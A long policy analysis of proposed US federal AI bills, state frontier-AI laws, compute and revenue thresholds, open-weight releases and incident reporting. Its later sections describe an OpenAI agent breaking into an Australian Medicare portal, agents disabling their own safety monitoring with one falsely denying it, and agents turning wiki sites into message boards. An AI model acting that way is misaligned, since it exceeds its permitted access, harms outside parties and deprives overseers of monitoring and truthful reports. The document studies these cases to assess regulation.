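Under MONITOR's licensing rules, a company needs a decision from the regulator before it can release a model, so a slow or hostile official could block the model by doing nothing. A deadline for each decision would prevent this, but a short one could force officials to decide before the testers had finished.

### Delay and competition with China

During the debate over SB 53, technology companies and investors argued that regulation would make the United States less competitive. The argument is stronger against these bills, because they could stop an American company from releasing a finished model while Chinese developers kept releasing theirs. Safety testing also harms the public if it delays a model that would have helped to find a medicine or fix software flaws.

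How much this matters depends on how long the government holds a model back. If American developers are several months ahead, a review of a few weeks would leave most of that lead intact, but years of strict limits on capability growth could eliminate it. SAFE would let CAISI set such limits, and officials could loosen them if foreign developers began to catch up. However, officials could also use that flexibility to justify never enforcing the limits, since a competitor will nearly always be close behind. An international agreement could reduce the pressure to loosen them, and the tools that *Pacing the Frontier* calls for might help countries check that others were complying.

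Some safety rules would also protect the American lead in AI. One example is requiring developers to guard their models' weights better, since a foreign government can catch up cheaply by stealing them.

Safety advocates have the opposite complaint, that SAFE would take effect too slowly. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed SAFE in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in the fall of 2026 that AI might become fully able to improve itself in 2027. If Clark is right, companies would have started automating research before the government had the power to limit it.

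The government needs time to write standards and hire people who can test frontier models. The European Union could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until two years after its AI Act entered into force, and it still began with a small staff. Some parts of SAFE need less preparation. Congress could require companies to start reporting incidents and telling CAISI how far they have automated their research within a few weeks, and give officials longer to write safety standards. State laws would remain in force during the wait, so SAFE would not create the gap in protection that the July version of FRONTIER would have.

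### Where the bills stand

| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House since July 23 |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Published by Trahan without Obernolte as a formal sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, after an outline on November 19 |
| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate on December 3 |
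| Anthropic's draft | Not a bill before Congress; Anthropic has promised revisions |

Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but it will have to start over in committee. The December bills are therefore mainly proposals for the next Congress.

Democrats will control the House from January, which should help Trahan, Beyer and Jacobs get committee hearings. They will probably still need Republican support, because President Trump has preferred voluntary agreements with AI companies and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. SAFE is the only one of the three December bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

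Trahan lost Republican support when she revised FRONTIER, though she said she was still talking to Obernolte. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had cosponsored the July version, was trying to add language on containing models during testing, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He had also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September.

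## Who is covered: compute tests, revenue tests and open-weight developers

The federal bills would give officials much stronger powers than the state laws do, including the power to block models, but those powers would apply only to the models the bills cover. Most frontier AI measures use a compute threshold to decide what they cover, and many American ones add a test of the developer's revenue or spending.

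| Measure | Test for the model | Test of money | Who can change the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | None | Commerce Department |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million in computing costs | A state agency, for the operations only |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | State legislatures |
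| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | None | European Commission |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, the most advanced technology and broad, serious risk | None for the safety duties | The government, by decree |
| Trump's June 2026 order | Classified test of hacking ability | None | Director of the National Security Agency |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version (proposed) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue and AI spending, for the two higher tiers | Commerce Department, upward only |

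South Korea's act took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires companies with the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. A presidential decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds the two other conditions in the table, so a company could train a system above the threshold and still argue that the safety duties don't apply. In the American states, the compute threshold alone determines whether a system is covered. The Korean penalties are small, at no more than 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

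The choice between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations greatly affects how many models are covered. According to CSIS, as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more above 10^25. The EU's threshold of 10^25 therefore covered about six times as many of the listed models as a threshold of 10^26 would have. When California legislators were considering SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave four examples of modern frontier models, none of which was among the three that Epoch listed above 10^26: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1.

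### The case for and against compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More computing power generally produces more capable models, and a company can calculate the total from its hardware and training plan before training begins. Outsiders can check the figure against records of which chips ran and for how long. Most small companies and universities can't afford that much computing, so they are exempt without a separate rule. Heim and Koessler proposed compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A model's capabilities should then determine which precautions it needs.

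Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Smaller models regularly outperform larger ones as developers improve their data and methods. Hooker suggests combining compute with other signs of risk and adjusting thresholds as the field changes, for example by covering the models in the top few percent by training compute each year.

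Efficiency gains are the easiest part of this objection to quantify. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. If that continues, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now will take:

- 10^26 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, after one year;
- 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, after two years.

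The compute needed for this ability would drop below the EU threshold after about 15 months. The largest models would take longer to match. Our World in Data reports Epoch's estimate that OpenAI used about 9.4 × 10^26 operations to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. At the same rate of progress, around the end of 2027 a developer could match that model with fewer than 10^26 operations and would then have no duties under the three state laws.

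These dates are rough. The sixfold figure describes general ability, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a virus, could fall faster or more slowly. Developers also keep many of their best methods secret, so competitors can't use them immediately. But a fixed threshold would last a decade only if the gains were far smaller. Even at twofold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about a thousandfold in ten years.

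Developers can also avoid the threshold through knowledge distillation, which gives a small model some of a large model's ability with a fraction of the computing. New York's original RAISE Act covered some distilled models. CSIS says this was probably a response to DeepSeek-R1, and that other techniques could produce small, powerful models without distillation, so the provision might soon have failed to cover the models it was meant for. Michigan's H.B. 4668, which is still pending, would instead cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer spent over $100 million on computing for such models in the previous year. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million on R1, but its total spending was much higher.

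Training compute also omits the computing used to run a model. A model that reasons for an hour can solve problems that it couldn't solve in a minute, and a user can run thousands of copies at once. A company could therefore make a product much more capable after release without increasing the compute that the law counts. A law could count this computing too, but the developer wouldn't know the total in advance because it would depend on how customers used the model.

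These objections are much stronger against using compute as the only test than against using it as a first filter. If a threshold catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because the state laws then don't require anyone to examine it. The EU can designate such a model, but the states would have to pass a new law to cover it.

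A single compute threshold also can't suit two different dangers. Legislators worried about abilities that nobody has seen before should raise the threshold as training runs grow, to keep the focus on the newest models. Those worried about a known danger, such as a chatbot that can guide a novice through making a virus, should lower it, because developers need less and less compute to train a model with that ability. CSIS mentions both possibilities. A law meant to prevent catastrophic misuse needs the lower threshold at least as much as the higher one.

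### Anthropic's models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added important new evidence to this debate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He said public estimates of training compute had usually been too high, and that better algorithms had driven recent progress more than bigger training runs had. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

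*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic clarified that its figure includes training done after a model's main run. California counts that training too. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions and thought they might include Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable.

If even one of Anthropic's models is above the compute threshold, the company remains a frontier developer under SB 53. The definition covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, and it has no expiry date. Anthropic also earns far more than $500 million a year, so it would be a large frontier developer. But many of SB 53's duties apply only to models above the threshold.

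| SB 53 duty | What still binds the developer | What lapses for a model below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one and follow it | The framework need not cover the model |
| Report on each new model | Required for models above the threshold | No report, and no summary of risk assessments |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Required for models above the threshold | No summary to the state |
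| Critical safety incidents | Required for models above the threshold | The law only encourages a report |
| Truthful statements | No misleading claims about following the framework | The ban on misleading claims about a model's catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff, and an anonymous channel | Protection for warning of a catastrophic danger from the model |

The last row follows from the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires an incident involving a frontier model. An employee who warned that a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a nerve agent would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which doesn't cover warnings about dangers that break no law.

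Anthropic could voluntarily cover its smaller models in its framework. A misleading statement about following the framework might then be unlawful even if it concerned one of those models, because the ban on misleading statements isn't limited to frontier models. It is less clear that California could penalize the company for failing to follow the framework for its smaller models, since the statute requires only a framework that applies to frontier models.

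A company whose models were all below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, however capable the models were. The state might not know how close they came to the threshold. California's reports on new models don't have to state how much computing went into them, and New York's disclosure statements cover ownership and contacts. Outsiders can't easily find out either, because about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, according to Our World in Data, and many of those are the newest leading models.

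The EU's lower threshold fits these models better. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be exempt from California's reporting duties but subject to all the duties in Article 55. However, Kaplan's article doesn't give a figure for each model, so some could be below the EU threshold too.

### Whom the revenue test spares

California legislators added a revenue test in July 2025 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

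The revenue test works well for a company with limited money and a single large model, but badly for one funded by investors instead of customers. A startup could raise $5 billion, spend most of it on training and sell nothing for two years. It would not need a safety framework, and it would not have to report to the state on risks from the models it used internally, even though all its models would be internal until its first release.

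The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. It could release several models in the meantime.

The revenue test counts revenue from any business and includes affiliates. A small laboratory owned by a big retailer would qualify once it trained a frontier model, so a large company can't avoid the duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary.

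The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limited reach and credits its two thresholds with giving the law a clear scope, but says the definition of a frontier model could be improved. Clarity helps startups, which can tell in minutes that the heavier duties don't apply to them. However, a spending test could be almost as clear and would cover well-funded startups that the revenue test misses.

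### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the largest developers as companies rather than tying rules to the properties of each model. The rules would apply based on a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development. Ball has since joined OpenAI.

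They argue that many of the dangers come from how a company works, because its security, internal use of models and response to warnings affect every model it builds. A spending trigger would also be harder to avoid than a compute threshold, because a company at the frontier has to spend heavily on staff and experiments even if its final training runs are efficient. A spending trigger would have covered all of Anthropic's models, regardless of how the company trained them.

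The main objection to a test based on AI research spending is that a small company can build a dangerous model, a point Bommasani and colleagues raised in California. Distillation makes the problem worse. Officials would also have to decide what counts as AI research spending at a company like Amazon or Google, where the same engineers and datacenters serve many products.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches, but it still would not cover a company that trained no model above 10^26 operations. A simpler fix for the state laws would be to keep 10^26 operations as the threshold for covering a company, then apply the duties to every model of similar ability that the company builds. This would cover Anthropic's smaller models without adding duties for startups.

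### Who can update the thresholds

No government appears to have changed its main compute threshold as of early December 2026. Trump revoked Biden's order before the Commerce Department had finalized any changes to its threshold. The European Commission can amend its 10^25 threshold but has not done so. South Korea's government can revise its decree without returning to the legislature.

California's Department of Technology must send legislators its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027. As of August, the state's register of agency reports listed no filing under its entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Singer and colleagues consider which companies to cover one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

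The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* tells the California Department of Technology what its advice should aim for. "Frontier developer" should describe companies that are themselves at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" should describe those that are well-resourced. The startup with $5 billion from investors is well-resourced, so the department has good grounds to recommend replacing or supplementing the revenue test. Kaplan's disclosure gives it similar grounds to reconsider the 10^26 threshold.

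Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the department must also weigh practical matters, including whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consider the views of groups including the open-source community.

Tests of what a model can do would track danger best, but a company can't run them before the model exists. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its main training run, is a compromise between compute and capability tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. As a legal test, loss would reflect better algorithms as well as larger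 training runs, and companies can forecast it. But as Kaplan points out, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Regulators would also need every company to measure loss on the same text.

The governor's office proposed a much broader scope on November 18, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended baseline standards that "all AI companies" must follow, with independent testing from training through deployment. The announcement doesn't specify whether this includes a three-person company that adapts someone else's model. If it does, small developers would lose the main protection that compute and revenue tests offer them. The standards could still be light for low-risk models,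 but each company would first have to show that its model was low-risk.

### Open-weight releases under the new laws

The laws adopted since 2024 don't exempt open-weight models from their catastrophic-risk rules. The duties before release are no harder for open-weight developers to meet than for others, but the duties after release are harder because the developer can no longer monitor or recall the model.

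California law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, all written with closed models in mind. One requires unauthorized access to a model's weights or unauthorized changes to them, but a developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence has authorized both. If someone removes a model's safeguards and an injury follows, the developer might have to report it if the licence forbids removing them, but not if the licence allows it. Another kind involves a model subverting its developer's monitoring, but developers do not monitor downloaded copies. Loss of control is also ambiguous for open-weight models, because their developers give up control on purpose.

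Open-weight developers object that they can't report incidents they don't know about. The state laws already address much of this concern, because their deadlines start only once a developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. The drawback for the public is that a developer that avoids looking for incidents will have little to report. The EU's code handles this better by requiring signatories to monitor outside sources. California also accepts reports from the public, which could matter more for open-weight models than for any others.

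The objection about liability is harder to resolve. In 2025, industry groups asked California to end a developer's responsibility for models that someone else had substantially modified. That would be fair to a developer whose model somebody had rebuilt for a purpose nobody could foresee. But removing safeguards also counts as modification, and it is the most predictable misuse of an open-weight model, so a blanket cutoff could excuse a company from considering the risk it most needed to test. A narrower rule could end responsibility only for changes the developer could not reasonably have anticipated.

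The federal SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. A closed-model company can reduce that risk by monitoring its agents and switching them off. An open-weight developer would face the same claims but could do neither, so strict liability could push it to stop publishing weights. Legislators could avoid this by making whoever runs the agent liable for how it is supervised, and the developer liable for defects it should have found before release.

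Emergency orders revive the 2024 dispute over requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. California's November recommendations and the AI Kill Switch Act would both require this ability, but open-weight developers cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. Good testing before release is therefore more important for open-weight models than for closed ones.

### Marginal risk and tests before release

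Open-weight developers also argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. The NTIA took the same approach in 2024. The argument has become stronger as capable Chinese models have spread, because an American company that withholds a similar model doesn't reduce the danger and leaves users with fewer alternatives.

OpenAI tested both the absolute and the marginal risk of its gpt-oss models before it published them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues describe fine-tuning gpt-oss to maximize its abilities in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models but did not substantially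 advance what such models could do.

The experiment shows that an open-weight developer can examine a danger before release that it can't control afterward. It also shows the limit of the marginal test. A small increase in risk over existing models was acceptable because the total risk was still low, but the same increase could be unacceptable once open-weight models came close to helping novices make weapons. Regulators therefore need to look at both the increase and the total.

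Developers may also be able to make open-weight models safer before release by filtering their training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in a prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering is a useful precaution for open-weight models, but it won't stop an attacker who already has the right documents.

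### Can American law reach Chinese open-weight models?

As written, the state laws can cover a Chinese developer. SB 53 doesn't limit its definition of a frontier developer to companies in California or the United States. New York's law covers models that operate at least partly in the state, which could include a copy of a Chinese model running on a server in Manhattan.

Many of these models fall below the compute thresholds, so they are excluded regardless of jurisdiction. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters. By the usual formula, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the one in the American state laws. Even if a Chinese model passed the state threshold, its developer would need more than $500 million in revenue before it had to have a safety framework. Alibaba, which publishes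 the Qwen models, easily meets the revenue test, but a research company with few sales might not.

Enforcement would be harder still, because a state can sue a foreign company but would have difficulty collecting a $1 million penalty from one with no American assets. Alibaba does business in the United States, so a court order could affect it more than a developer that only posts files online. The EU is in a somewhat stronger position because it requires foreign providers of models with systemic risk, including open-source ones, to appoint a representative in the EU. It can also restrict a model's sale there.

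The federal government could also act against American companies that host Chinese models, using the Commerce Department's powers to restrict transactions involving technology from foreign adversaries. A restriction could take a model off the major cloud services, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep running it.

The remaining gap concerns altered copies of open-weight models. An American who strips the safeguards from a Chinese model usually does far too little training to become a frontier developer under state law, or a provider under the EU's rule on modified models. The cloud company renting out the computers isn't a developer either. Unless the original model crosses the threshold and a state can enforce its law against the developer, nobody has a duty under the frontier laws to assess the altered model or report what it does. Criminal law still applies to anyone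 who uses it to cause harm.

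## How the measures would treat a real loss-of-control incident

Even when a law covers the developer and the model, whether anyone must report what the model did depends on how the law defines an incident. Two cases that came to light in the fall of 2026 test these definitions. In one, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal. In the other, OpenAI's agents weakened the systems the company uses to monitor them. Neither is known to have caused any injury.

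### How the texts word loss of control

| Text | Wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| State laws, on catastrophic risk | A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Escapes with no foreseeable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| State laws, on incidents causing injury | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Escapes that harm only data, property or privacy |
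| State laws, on deception | A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Deceiving outsiders, or disobeying the developer openly |
| EU code of practice | Humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Arguably, brief episodes that the company could have stopped |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control | Agents that do damage while pursuing an ordinary task |

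The state laws do not define "loss of control". Because of the injury requirement, a developer would probably have nothing to report if its agent escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, but would have to report the incident if the agent caused a minor injury.

The state definitions cover events inside a company before release. California's reporting form must include a field for whether an incident involved internal use. But a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, this excludes a model that causes trouble during training, before it has passed the threshold.

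These limits fit poorly with the legislators' stated purpose for the rule. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) describe timely reports as a way for the government to respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. Under a definition that mostly requires death or injury, reports will often come too late for that.

The EU's wording is broader, but it describes a risk that companies must assess, while the deadlines for reporting incidents depend on a separate list of harms and security breaches. A company could therefore lose control of a model, as the code describes it, without any of the listed harms or breaches occurring.

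China's framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, is guidance and sets no deadline for reporting incidents. One of its principles is preventing loss of control. It also uses "loss of control" to describe the uncontrolled spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which would count as misuse in American and European texts.

Developers apply these definitions before any official does, so their interpretation matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with both SB 53 and the EU code, combines the two definitions of loss of control. The combined definition includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. California's list also includes cyberattacks, but OpenAI puts those under a separate heading, which mainly describes a model helping human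 attackers. If a model broke into a computer system without being asked, the incident wouldn't fit neatly under either heading. The framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting around oversight.

### Whom a developer must tell

| Measure | In force | Who receives the report | Normal deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027 |
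| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual report on AI safety risks |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law from January 1, 2027; incident reporting from January 1, 2028 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Annual report, starting in 2029 |
| EU code of practice | Since August 2025, with enforcement of the AI Act's duties a year later | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No required publication |
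| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 29, 2026 | A committee of the company's own board | None | No required publication |

Illinois's law takes effect at the start of 2027, but its core duties, including incident reporting, begin on January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The date for the state's first public report comes from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells software to governments. Neither OpenAI case appears to have involved the kind of emergency that triggers the states' 24-hour deadline.

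Developers have to tell states little about an incident. A report to California must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and must say whether the incident involved internal use. New York will require the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. A developer doesn't have to explain the cause or name the victim.

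None of the five measures expressly requires a developer to warn the organization its model has attacked. California's statute allows the state to pass a report to its legislature, its governor, state agencies or the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the EU can share confidential information with other countries if it has an agreement with them.

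### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was working on a request to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information, deleted data or kept access to the portal.

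OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after learning of it.

SB 53 was in force throughout, but the breach almost certainly didn't qualify as a critical safety incident. No one was hurt, the agent didn't take or alter a frontier model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deceiving the developer doesn't seem to apply either, because the agent got past Australia's defenses and nothing published suggests that it deceived OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the agent's model was above the law's compute threshold. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had until August 27 to report it to California.

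The New York and Illinois laws weren't in force at the time. After they take effect, their shorter deadlines still wouldn't help with a similar breach, because both laws use California's definition.

The EU code is the most likely of the measures to have required a report, because OpenAI signed it and it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. If the breach counted, the code's five-day deadline required OpenAI to tell the AI Office by August 17 at the latest. The Commission had its enforcement powers by then, so it could have acted on a missed deadline.

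But as with the RubyGems incident, it is unclear whether the breach was serious enough. The victim was also outside the EU, while the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market. Whether the Act covers internal testing is disputed too, so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't apply to this agent.

The White House accord did not cover this breach because it came later. Its promise of controls against hacking would apply to a similar breach today, but the company would not have to tell the government or the victim about it.

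### Australia's response

The Australian government made the breach public in late September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the slow disclosure. It also reports that the hack may have compromised three other government systems. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Albanese as saying OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach.

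Australia caused some of the delay. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. A reporting law would need to name a recipient who is always on duty and knows whom to alert.

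The government set up a taskforce and had its agencies carry out a "rapid review". The breach also strengthened the government's case for introducing dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

The most useful rule for Australia would be a duty to warn anyone whose systems an agent has entered without permission. A 72-hour deadline starting on August 12 would have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia by August 15, almost four weeks earlier than it did. Australia has a good claim to impose such a duty because the harm happened there.

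That rule would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach, which may have been as long as 54 days. Reporting deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident, so they work best alongside a duty to look for incidents. OpenAI itself proposed a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation when it asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that request on August 24, more than two weeks before the company told Australia about the Medicare breach.

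### The agents that weakened their monitoring

On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents disabled or weakened internal safety monitoring. The agents took routine instructions as permission to do so, and one later falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behavior could be a "benign" form of over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the agents were doing ordinary coding work.

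These cases did less visible damage than the Medicare breach but come closer to SB 53's definition. The clause on deception requires a frontier model to meet four conditions at once:

- It subverts its developer's controls or monitoring, which both agents appear to have done.
- It does so outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, which routine coding work would satisfy.
- It uses deceptive techniques against the developer to do so.
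- It acts in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

It is doubtful that the incident involved deception. An agent that openly switches off a monitor because it misread its instructions as permission hasn't deceived anyone. The false denial looks more like deception, though it came after the agent had weakened the monitoring. California could argue that the denial helped keep the monitoring weak by hiding the problem. OpenAI could answer that models often describe their own past actions wrongly without aiming to mislead anyone.

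The condition on catastrophic risk is even harder to apply. Weakening a monitor during a coding task doesn't bring anyone close to a mass-casualty event. But developers rely on monitoring to catch dangerous behavior, so a tendency to disable it could increase the risk wherever they use the same model. The statute doesn't specify how large an increase is "material".

Arnold and Llerena also found increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet in the Hugging Face breach. They thought OpenAI's models had arguably deceived the company by using stolen answers to complete a test. The exclusion for tests arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the exercise to measure hacking skill and hadn't planned an attack on a real company. California later concluded that the breach fell below its threshold.

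Based on the published facts, OpenAI probably had no duty to tell California about the agent that made no false denial. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the agent that made one. If that incident qualified, the company had 15 days to report it, but these reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether it filed one.

From January, New York's wording could make a developer decide sooner whether to report a case like this. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), companies in New York must report an incident they reasonably believe has occurred, while California requires a report only once one has definitely taken place. A developer would still need reason to believe that the case met all four conditions, and Illinois's law has the same limit.

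The EU code was in force, but its incident list fits these cases poorly, because no one was injured and the agents apparently didn't enter anyone else's systems. To fit them to the list, the AI Office would have to treat the weakened monitoring as a serious breach of OpenAI's own security. The office might instead learn of the problem through OpenAI's risk assessments. OpenAI's framework includes conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks "may no longer hold", and an agent disabling its monitor could be one of them. The second of the framework's three risk tiers for loss of control describes models that can exploit gaps in monitoring.

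Under the White House accord, this would be a failure of the controls companies promised to maintain. The company's internal team and auditor should report such failures to the board committee, though the first deadlines for setting up these arrangements are at the end of December. The federal task force had warned companies about late notification only days before OpenAI published its account, but had not yet built a system for receiving reports.

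### Objections to reporting incidents

The complaint that the triggers are vague is justified. Arnold and Llerena observe that a developer may have to investigate to find out whether a model was deceptive, although the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or expose failures of safety and security. "Unexpected" is vague too, because agents do surprising things every day. Regulators could write more concrete triggers, such as an agent entering an outsider's system without permission or disabling a safety monitor. Those two triggers would have covered both OpenAI cases without requiring anyone to judge the agent's intent.

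Another complaint is that the deadlines are too short. New York's 72-hour limit was among the most contentious points in the negotiations over RAISE, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Companies worry about having to report before they understand what happened, while their engineers should be containing the problem. But the first report can be very short, and California lets companies amend it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice, followed by a fuller account after the company has resolved the incident. They would also allow more time for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach. A regulator can often wait for the fuller account, but a victim needs to know quickly so that it can repair its systems.

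The industry groups' worry about thefts from state agencies applies to incident reports too, because a detailed report could show attackers how to repeat a break-in. California requires officials to consider cybersecurity and trade secrets before passing the reports on. The short statement the law requires needn't describe any technique. But brevity and secrecy make the reports less useful. Some state laws limit the sharing of what companies disclose about internal use. Arnold and Llerena criticize these limits because the federal government is usually better equipped to handle a national security threat.

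Broader triggers would produce more false alarms. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one in a million led to a report, a state agency would receive thousands of reports, most of them probably trivial. Companies could report serious events individually and group minor ones into a periodic summary. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a similar filter for deciding when governments should alert one another. The filter first checks that AI helped to cause the event and that the event is within scope. It then escalates a few kinds of case immediately, including loss of developer control, because waiting for confirmed harm could leave too little time to act.

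A reporting duty can also penalize the companies that search hardest, since a developer that never reviews its old runs will find fewer incidents to report. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by testing less. They would also let companies submit some information anonymously.

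### Voluntary disclosure

So far, the public has learned more about these incidents from companies, victims and journalists than from official incident reports. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged in early September that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, after a news investigation found they had taken over a German wiki. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the case didn't fit the EU code's deadlines for security breaches or serious harm.

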